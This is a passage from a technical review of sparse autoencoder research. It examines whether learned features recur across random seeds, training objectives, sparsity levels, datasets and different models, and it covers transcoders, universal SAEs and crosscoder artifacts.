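| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. It usually holds within a single type of SAE. For example, raising k improves a TopK SAE's reconstruction but makes its features less stable. The trade-off is less consistent across types. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 but has a third as many unstable features. ReLU with 91 active latents nearly matches TopK with 32 on explained variance and is clearly more stable, though it uses almost three times as many latents per token.

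### Longer training and pooled dictionaries

Some instability comes from too little training. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in their TopK SAEs fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8 percent. It was about 10 percent in their main experiment, which used 1 billion tokens. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. Longer training would therefore make some of the in-between features stable without eliminating the unstable group.

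An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still need more training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 50 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But under a rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the BatchTopK SAE shared 2 percent of its latents with its reference when trained on 5 million activations, and still only 29 percent when trained on 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent.

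This experiment varied the amount of data and probably not the seed. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, the dictionaries came out different despite the shared starting point.

Another way to get a stable dictionary is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They started a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, then trained it briefly on about two million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. After the same brief training, an SAE started from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one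 started from random weights.

The pooled SAE was slightly better than an ordinary one at classifying texts with a single latent and had better explanations. It was slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept without disturbing others. So a dictionary can be stable without reconstructing badly, but building it requires several training runs. Its stability is partly a result of the procedure, which selects features that reappear. A stricter test would build two such dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

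During the brief training, some of the selected features shifted towards directions that reappear less often. Training rewarded only reconstruction, so these directions must have helped with it. This is evidence that they are not just noise, and it is consistent with their being one of several ways to cover a shared subspace.

### Predicting stability from one run

Few researchers can afford to train dozens of SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (November 2026) showed that a single SAE provides much of the information about which latents are stable across seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other dictionaries, and as unstable if it had a match in neither. With 64 active latents and one billion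 tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's stability from six of its properties in a single dictionary, including how often it is active, how strongly, and how much the reconstruction suffers without it. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the classifier ranks the stable one higher 87 percent of the time. With frequency alone, the figure is 61 percent, which fits the wide spread that Song and colleagues found among equally frequent latents.

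The best single predictor was neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It reached 82 percent on its own. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave runs some freedom to choose different directions.

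Two checks make it unlikely that latents in crowded regions pass the threshold just by landing near an unrelated neighbor. First, the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No match then reached 0.7, and crowding did not help predict which latents came closest. Second, the activations of a stable latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. So the other dictionary had found the same feature. This counts against the view that a dictionary picks its axes freely within a shared subspace, at least in crowded regions.

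Leaving out latents that matched in one dictionary but not the other, and latents that were rarely active, made the classifier's task easier. When trained on Pythia-70M, the classifier did almost as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on that model. On GPT-2, it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's typical values. It then scored 77 percent, compared with 82 percent for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

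Two latents that respond to the same inputs may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by removing each latent of a matched pair and comparing the effects on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share beside the usual count of pairs with high cosine similarity.

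### Why the figures differ

These results seem hard to reconcile.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Share matched in one other run, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine, decoder | 0.82 |
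| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a match, decoder | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Share matched in both other runs, decoder | 64% |

An average cosine of about 0.80 is consistent with a shared fraction of 42 percent. If 42 percent of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.65, the average would be about 0.80, but only 42 percent would pass the threshold. Measured agreement also depends on the choice of measure, even for the same dictionaries. For SAEs trained on the tiny language model TinyStories-1M, Suvorikova and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.41 by decoder direction, and of 0.48 or 0.57 by two measures based on activations.

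But the choice of statistic explains only part of the difference, because Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries also agreed less than those in the other two studies. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries had an average best match of 0.79, close to the PW-MCC on Pythia-160M, and 64 percent of their latents were stable. For Song and colleagues, the average and spread of the similarities imply that more than half of the pairs were above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so their overall average must be below 0.72.

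One reason is their stricter rule, which also requires the encoders to match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M with a penalty on large weights. About 50 percent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only about 35 percent also met the encoder requirement. If the requirement reduced the share by the same proportion on GPT-2, the average of 75 percent would fall to a little over 50.

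Tuning also affects how well SAEs from different seeds agree. Song and colleagues chose the setting of each SAE type that gave the highest agreement, which for TopK on Pythia was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also found more agreement at smaller k in their TopK experiments. For an SAE trained on Pythia-70M with k = 256, only 3 percent of all latents and 16 percent of those still in use were stable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 256 is hardly sparse.

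Width probably contributes as well, since Paulo and Belrose used twice as many latents as Song and colleagues and found that overlap falls as their dictionaries grow. But they also trained on 16 times as much text, which should have raised agreement. The effect of activation type is harder to judge, because MLP outputs gave more overlap than the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

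#### TopK or ReLU?

Results also differ on which type of SAE is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable on two other models, with stability scores of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for ReLU on Gemma-2-2B.

Part of the answer is that dead latents lower any average over the whole dictionary, because a latent that never activates has learned nothing that another run could reproduce. The ReLU SAEs on Pythia had more latents that were rarely or never active than the TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives dead latents. Only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of their ReLU latents were unstable, so few can have been dead.

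Sparsity may explain the rest of the difference. The stable ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had 62 or 91 active latents per token. Ghosh and colleagues tried the same range of penalties as Song and colleagues on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the weakest penalty left about 1,300 latents active. The ReLU SAEs that scored lower than TopK SAEs used stronger penalties than this weakest one, but they could still have been much less sparse than the ones on GPT-2. On Pythia, the best ReLU result came from the strongest penalty in the range, so a stronger penalty might have given a better one.

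Neither explanation is certain, because the comparisons also used different models. Training both types of autoencoder on both GPT-2 and Pythia would show whether the model matters, provided that they had equal numbers of active latents and the score excluded dead ones. The results should also include explained variance, because a dictionary whose features recur more often across seeds may be leaving out whatever is hard to reproduce.

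#### What remains unexplained

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results for TopK SAEs. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the share of unstable features from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Larger models don't always give less stable features either. Gemma-2 2B is far larger than GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, but at most about 4 percent of its features were unstable at any layer or width they tried. So the low figure for Llama 3 8B may have more to do with that SAE's width or training time than with the size of the model.

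The widest gap is between two studies that used TopK on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. When Jedryszek and Crook trained without a weight penalty, fewer than 10 percent of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and under 2 percent met the stricter rule. Lim and colleagues got 64 percent at k = 64. Their dictionaries were half as wide, and they revived dead latents during training. The amount of training could matter even more. After 50 million tokens, only 15 percent of the latents Lim and colleagues classified were stable, compared with 76 percent after a billion.

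The weight penalty raised the strictly shared fraction to about 35 percent of the surviving latents, but at k = 40 only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by shrinking the dictionary to a more suitable size, and that an ordinary SAE of that size might learn similar features, but they did not test this.

All of these figures may somewhat overstate how often features return. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same text in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Two teams working separately would also use a different text order, and most likely different text.

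## Do different training objectives, sparsity levels and datasets give the same features?

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can't reveal mistakes caused by the objective, because every run shares it. Changing the objective is a harder test, since each objective implies a different definition of a feature. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), even the standard activation rules correspond to different sparsity penalties. Other objectives reward preserving the model's output or imitating one of its layers, rather than reconstructing the activations.

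If two dictionaries trained with different objectives disagree, the cause may be chance, as with different random seeds. But one objective may also suit the model better, or each may find features that the other can't represent.

### What each activation rule can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's activation rule determines which concepts its latents can single out. A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x + b > 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a JumpReLU latent is active on the same kind of region. Suppose three concepts produce activations at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. Any boundary that puts 2 on the active side also puts 1 or 3 there, so no ReLU latent can respond to the middle concept alone.

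TopK latents compete with each other, so the regions where they activate can have more flexible shapes, which lets them separate concepts that lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on synthetic clusters, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster far from the origin, but never exceeded 0.5 for a closer cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. In the other test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions. BatchTopK should handle this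 variation better than TopK because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

Their redesigned SAE, SpaDE, gives each latent a location wᵢ instead of a direction and computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x)), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|^2 .$$

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input, and many of the numbers are usually zero. With locations at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an input of 2 gives activations of (0, 1, 0), and an input of 2.2 gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). The middle concept now has its own latent. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On the image model DINOv2, its best latents also matched the ten classes of a small image collection more closely than the other designs' best latents did.

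Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that these tests favour SpaDE, because the concepts in them are clusters that never occur together. Under the linear representation hypothesis, features vary in strength and add together, so a latent tied to one location represents them poorly. Still, the results show that the activation rule can make a dictionary miss a concept, however often one retrains it.

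Other parts of the training recipe can matter more than the activation rule. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much removing single features damages Gemma-2-2B's predictions. The damage differed little between TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width, but two JumpReLU SAEs with different recipes had median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a logarithmic scale.

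### Rebuilding activations or preserving the output

An ordinary SAE is rewarded for reconstructing anything that varies a lot in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They fed the SAE's reconstruction through the rest of GPT-2 and penalized any change in the next-token probabilities. Because the altered activations might produce the same output through different computations, they also trained a second version that was additionally required to reproduce the activations of all later layers.

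The table compares three SAEs on the residual stream at layer 6 that do similar damage to GPT-2's predictions.

| What the SAE must preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents for the same result, so much of what it represents has little effect on the output. Some of the extra latents capture fine detail. For instance, the ordinary SAE has separate latents for "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by", while the combined SAE has latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

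However, training an SAE only to preserve the model's output does not determine which dictionary it learns. When Braun and colleagues changed the seed, which also changed the sample of text, the ordinary and combined SAEs found similar features, but the output-only SAEs found quite different ones. The output-only SAEs' reconstructions also led to very different activations in the later layers, so GPT-2 was reaching the same predictions in a different way. Few of their directions had a close counterpart in the ordinary dictionary. The combined SAE's directions fell into two groups, one with close counterparts there and one without.

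An ordinary SAE can be repeatable and still misleading, as a case at layer 10 shows. On a map of both dictionaries, one region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the combined one. The 593 had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the direction in which GPT-2's activations vary most. Braun and colleagues replaced the activations' values along that direction with values from other texts, at every position except the first. This barely changed the output, and changed it less than doing the same for any of the next 29 principal components. Hundreds of latents were therefore helping to track a quantity that GPT-2 hardly uses after the first token.

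### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to approximate an MLP layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. An early comparison, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE trained on the layer's input. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

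*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found a larger gap. On Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, detection scores were 70 percent for an SAE and 79 percent for a transcoder. The transcoder increased the model's loss slightly more (1.23 percent against 1.10). Adding a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output lowered the increase to 0.73 percent and left the latents just as interpretable. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders in an image generator were as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity, or modestly better. None of these comparisons tested whether the two methods find the same features.

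Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) test this more directly in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories in which only the 8 strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer stay active. Each MLP layer's output is then exactly a sum of at most eight known directions. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with the correct width and k. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

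The SAE's low score counts against the realist view, because this layer meets that view's main assumption by construction. The layer also has 256 dimensions, while the compressed sensing estimate, k ln(n/k), is that about 55 are needed. The SAE therefore presumably fails because of its training or its one-step encoder, not because the layer lacks information.

The transcoder had an advantage, though, because it computes its output in almost exactly the same way as the layer itself. It multiplies by a matrix, keeps the eight largest results and multiplies by another matrix. Layers in ordinary models are less sparse, so a transcoder of this kind can only approximate them.

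*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders for ordinary models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Many latents were near copies of single neurons, with cosine similarities above about 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies account for more than half of all latent activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. About 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron copies (94 percent) recurred across seeds, compared with about 9 percent of the other latents. Many of these other latents had moved little from their random starting directions during training.

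Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input, with that of the real layer and found a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron copies alone gave the same similarity, while the remaining latents alone gave about 0.05. These remaining latents can still be informative. When they looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, transcoder latents responded to the right phrase in 76 percent of cases and single neurons in almost none. It is unclear whether the model itself uses such phrase detectors.

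A further experiment showed that transcoders trained on the same objective can reach the same loss with very different dictionaries, depending on where training starts. When a transcoder started from the neurons' directions, 92 percent of its latents ended up with an encoder cosine above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start.

### Setting the wrong sparsity level

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active latents, and that an SAE with too few learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat this number as a trade-off, since using fewer latents makes the SAE easier to interpret but worsens its reconstruction.

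The cause is similar to hedging in narrow dictionaries. For example, suppose features A and B are at right angles, each has strength 1, and B is present on half of the tokens that contain A. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent per token. If its latent for A points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.5. If the latent tilts 32 degrees towards B, the errors are about 0.28 and 0.11, and the average falls to 0.19, so training will tilt the latent towards B.

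Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on synthetic data with five features, two of them active on average. They started the SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. When one feature tended to occur together with each of the other four, the latents for those four all gained a small component of that feature. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

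With 50 features, 11 of them active, an SAE limited to 5 active latents learned mixtures of features and had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would pick the wrong dictionary. An SAE allowed 18 active latents also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. An SAE recovered the features when its limit started too high and gradually came down to 11, but not when it started too low.

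To detect the problem without known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions overlap. For h latents, they average the absolute cosine over all pairs:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so the score should be lowest at the correct sparsity level, as it was in the synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and sparse probing worked best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

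The score is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it barely changed over a wide range of settings. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single number of active latents may not suit them all. A low score also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. Principal components, for example, would score zero because they are always at right angles to each other.

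These results make agreement between seeds harder to interpret. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement on Pythia-160M at k = 20, but that k may be far too low if Pythia resembles the two larger models. The correlations that cause mixing are in the data, so the runs could agree because they all mix the same features in the same way.

### Changing the text

The training text can affect a dictionary more than the seed or the type of SAE. In a 2025 experiment on GPT-2 Small, about 55 percent of latents had a close match between SAEs trained with different seeds, and 54 to 60 percent had one between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Only 6 to 29 percent had a close match between SAEs trained on different texts. The share was lowest between a broad collection of web text and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories.

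Two dictionaries can have low overlap without either being wrong, because each tends to represent whatever is common in its training text. One trained on children's stories, for example, is unlikely to have a latent for legal citations. Low overlap would be more worrying if the same concept had a different direction in each dictionary. Counting matches over the whole dictionary can't separate these two cases. Comparing only latents that are active on text common to both datasets would separate them better.

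*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on text that the model generates from only a beginning-of-text marker. A model is unlikely to generate text in a format it hasn't learned, so this addresses the earlier worry about an SAE learning Wikipedia's citation syntax from a model that wasn't trained on it.

Training SAEs on the model's own text had mixed benefits. Cho and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on each kind of text and measured the share of latents found in both. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29 percent with the model's own text, 23 percent with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, and 13 to 22 percent with collections of instructions and answers, which differ from Pythia's training data. But ordinary web text usually did at least as well as the model's own. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three sources gave about 10 percent.

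They also counted "fake features", which they define as latents active on more than a tenth of randomly generated token sequences. The label is too strong, since a model also computes something on random tokens, and a latent that tracks position in the text could be active there for good reason. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these latents in five of seven models, and did better in 12 of 18 text classification comparisons. However, generated text may seldom cover things the model knows but rarely writes about without a prompt.

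### What agreement across methods would add

Agreement between methods is informative to the extent that the methods would go wrong in different ways. The latents at layer 10 of GPT-2 recur across random seeds but don't match those of the combined SAE, because only the ordinary objective rewards tracking a direction that the model barely uses. A feature that appears under both objectives is therefore much less likely to reflect such a direction.

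Comparing training objectives would miss other errors. In the example of blue and red squares and circles, an output-trained SAE would still give each combination its own latent, because it is also trained to be sparse. Changing the sparsity level would be a better check here. A pattern in the text can also show up under every objective if all the SAEs are trained on that text.

The neuron copies in transcoders are the best current example of agreement between different approaches. The transcoder latents that recur are mostly copies of neurons, even though the training objective doesn't refer to neurons. The agreement is not fully independent, because a transcoder is built much like an MLP layer and copying neurons is an easy solution. It is also weak evidence about features in the residual stream, which has no neurons to copy.

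## Do different models share features?

Dictionaries trained on the same model may agree because of a quirk of that model, but a feature that turns up in several separately trained models can't be a quirk of any one of them. Bricken and colleagues thought such features would be significant evidence that dictionary learning finds something real, or at least reproducible.

### Early comparisons

The question is older than SAEs. Li and colleagues studied "convergent learning" in 2015, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites their work as part of the evidence that networks with different starting weights often develop similar features. Since Li's study, Gurnee and colleagues have correlated the neurons of different GPT-2 models and reported some "universal neurons".

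Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison with SAEs, training a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each of two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. For each latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same for the models' neurons. The comparison slightly favored the latents, since each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

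Latents that respond to the same text can seem to affect the output differently. For example, the activations of two latents that respond to "pone", part of a journal's name in citations, correlate at 0.98. Their effects on the whole vocabulary correlate negatively, but both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their effects differ only on implausible tokens.

Bricken and colleagues compared models that had the same architecture and training data, and called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

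### Language models of different sizes

Lan and colleagues compared larger models, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They paired latents whose activations correlate across the two models, then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the decoder directions of those latents are arranged similarly in both. Correlating activations token by token requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so most of their comparisons are within one model family.

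The middle layers scored highest. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored about 0.0004. Unlike RSA, SVCCA ignores stretching, so the two sets of directions may be related by a linear map that changes many of the distances. But 0.195 is less weak than it sounds, because Lan and colleagues got an RSA score of just 0.25 when they compared Gemma-1-2B with its own instruction-tuned version.

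Matched latents can easily score higher than random pairs, which may put a latent for "Monday" with one for computer code. A stricter test shuffles the pairs within a topic. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, this shuffling lowered the SVCCA score from 0.59 to 0.05 for 228 time-word latents and from 0.83 to 0.15 for 24 emotion latents. Between two Gemma models, most topics also scored significantly higher than their shuffled pairs, but the 21 country latents did not (0.39 against 0.17, p = 0.07). So the match usually goes beyond a rough grouping by topic.

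The selection of correlated pairs limits the conclusion. After removing poor matches, Lan and colleagues typically had about 20 percent of the pairs left, and only 7 percent for two Llama models, so the scores don't measure how many features two models share. The correlations also come from small samples. In the 22,500 tokens used for Gemma, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 fires two or three times.

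A low similarity score may result from the SAEs rather than from differences between the models. Lan and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on Pythia-70m with 100 million tokens, changing only the seed, and SAEs for the same layer had an average SVCCA score of just 0.376. In their experiments with SAEs trained on so little text, about 2 to 4 percent of feature pairs passed the filters, compared with 20 to 30 percent for public SAEs, some of which were trained on 8 billion tokens.

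Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs for Pythia-70m with SAEs for a copy whose layers had random weights. The similarity scores were very low, and they conclude that their method detects what models have learned and not just the sparsity of text. However, this control does not compare two randomized networks with each other, which would show how much similarity the text can produce without any learning in the layers.

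### Image models and brains

Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs reveal similarities between models that superposition hides. They trained two copies each of the image classifiers ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, changing only the seed, and compared the copies at an intermediate and a deep layer. In ViT, SAE latents had higher soft-matching scores than neurons at both layers, with a larger gain at the deep one. In ResNet50, the latents scored higher than neurons at the deep layer but lower at the intermediate one.

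They suggest that deep layers represent more complex and sparser features, which are more likely to be in superposition. At ResNet50's intermediate layer, the features may already have been separate enough that the SAE's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further. This is plausible, but they tested only two layers per network, so differences in SAE quality could produce the same pattern.

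Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. SAE latents from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the largest toy model. They suspect that the errors of the two SAEs add up and that redundant latents complicate the regression.

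This fall is evidence against the two SAEs having found the same features. If they had, each latent would have a counterpart that predicts it almost perfectly. But the fall doesn't show that the networks themselves differ, because even two SAEs trained on a single network leave many latents unmatched. Soft matching can still improve because neurons match so poorly one to one that even imperfectly matched latents do better.

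Longon and colleagues then predicted brain activity in four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs three times in a scanner. For one of them, using latents instead of neurons improved predictions of activity in higher visual areas by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for ViT. Results for the other three were similar. The SAEs were trained without any brain data, which makes the gain more impressive. But a latent is a nonlinear function of the neurons, so a linear regression on latents can capture relationships that one on neurons cannot. Longon and colleagues accept that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of disentangling existing ones.

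The vision results of Liu and colleagues are harder to interpret. They compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP models, and in most cases one layer's SAE latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But the SAEs were trained jointly, with an objective that rewarded decoding one layer's latents into the other layer's activations, so the regression tested nearly the same thing. The abstract also mentions language models, but the paper's evidence comes only from vision.

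Individual brains also resemble each other in some ways. Liu and colleagues note that some cells, such as those selective for faces, have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and even species. Longon and colleagues cite evidence that small regions in different people's brains have similar tuning, and suggest that networks may converge on similar ways of mixing features. Haxby and colleagues, by contrast, argue that people share the geometry of their response patterns, and treat local tuning as secondary. These views are compatible if a few important features have a fixed place in every brain and most others don't.

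Hyperalignment lets researchers study both what people share and how they differ. Averaging removes most of each person's peculiarities from the common template, but that person's aligned responses still contain them.

### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models favours what they share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, the procedure picks a model i at random, encodes its activations as Z⁽ⁱ⁾, and decodes them into the activations A⁽ʲ⁾ of every model:

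$$L = \sum_{j} \|A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)}\|_F .$$

A latent that meant "dog face" in one model and "bolt" in another would reconstruct badly, so training pushes each latent towards one meaning. Each model has a separate encoder, so we can check whether a latent fires in all three models.

Thasarathan and colleagues used an entropy score to measure how evenly each latent's activity is spread over the three models. The score is 1 if the latent fires equally often in all three, 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1, and a second group was centred on about 0.6.

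Latents that fire equally often in different models may still fire on different images. For roughly the 100 most important latents, 50 to 80 percent of activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others. The overall share was 27 percent for DINOv2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP.

One group of researchers concluded that the most important concepts are highly universal. They found that a latent's importance correlated at 0.63 with how often it fired in all models at once, and at 0.89 among latents that did so at least 1,000 times. Some of this correlation is automatic, because they calculated importance from a latent's average activation. A latent that fires more often tends to have a higher average and also to fire in all models at once more often.

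The method can also find features specific to one model. Some latents fired only for DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. This fits DINOv2's training, which teaches it to match different views of the same image.

Only 38 percent of the universal latents for ViT had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent from an SAE trained on ViT alone. The figures were 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But separate training runs on the same model can also produce different latents. In the experiment by Fel and colleagues, two ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 had an average agreement of only 0.54. We can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from joint training without a second separately trained SAE.

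### When a shared feature looks exclusive

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to find what fine-tuning changes in a model. In the version used for this purpose, one encoder reads the activations of the base model and the chat model together and produces a single set of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model. If its base direction has shrunk to nothing, the latent appears to be new in the chat model. The usual score is

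$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a latent exclusive to the chat model, 0 for one exclusive to the base model, and ½ for one with directions of equal length.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. An active latent with activation f pays a penalty proportional to

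$$f\,(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|).$$

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of strength. Reconstructing the concept at strength s in the base model gives a loss of (0.1 − s)² + 0.3s, which is lowest at s = 0. In the chat model, the loss is lowest at s = 0.85. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero and Δ is 1, although both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

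A crosscoder can also learn two latents for a shared concept, one for each model, which is called latent decoupling. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, the L1 penalty counts a total strength of 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or two separate ones, so it doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does favor it, because it limits the number of active latents and the shared version uses only one.

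To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They scale the latent's contribution to best fit those activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They compute the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses.

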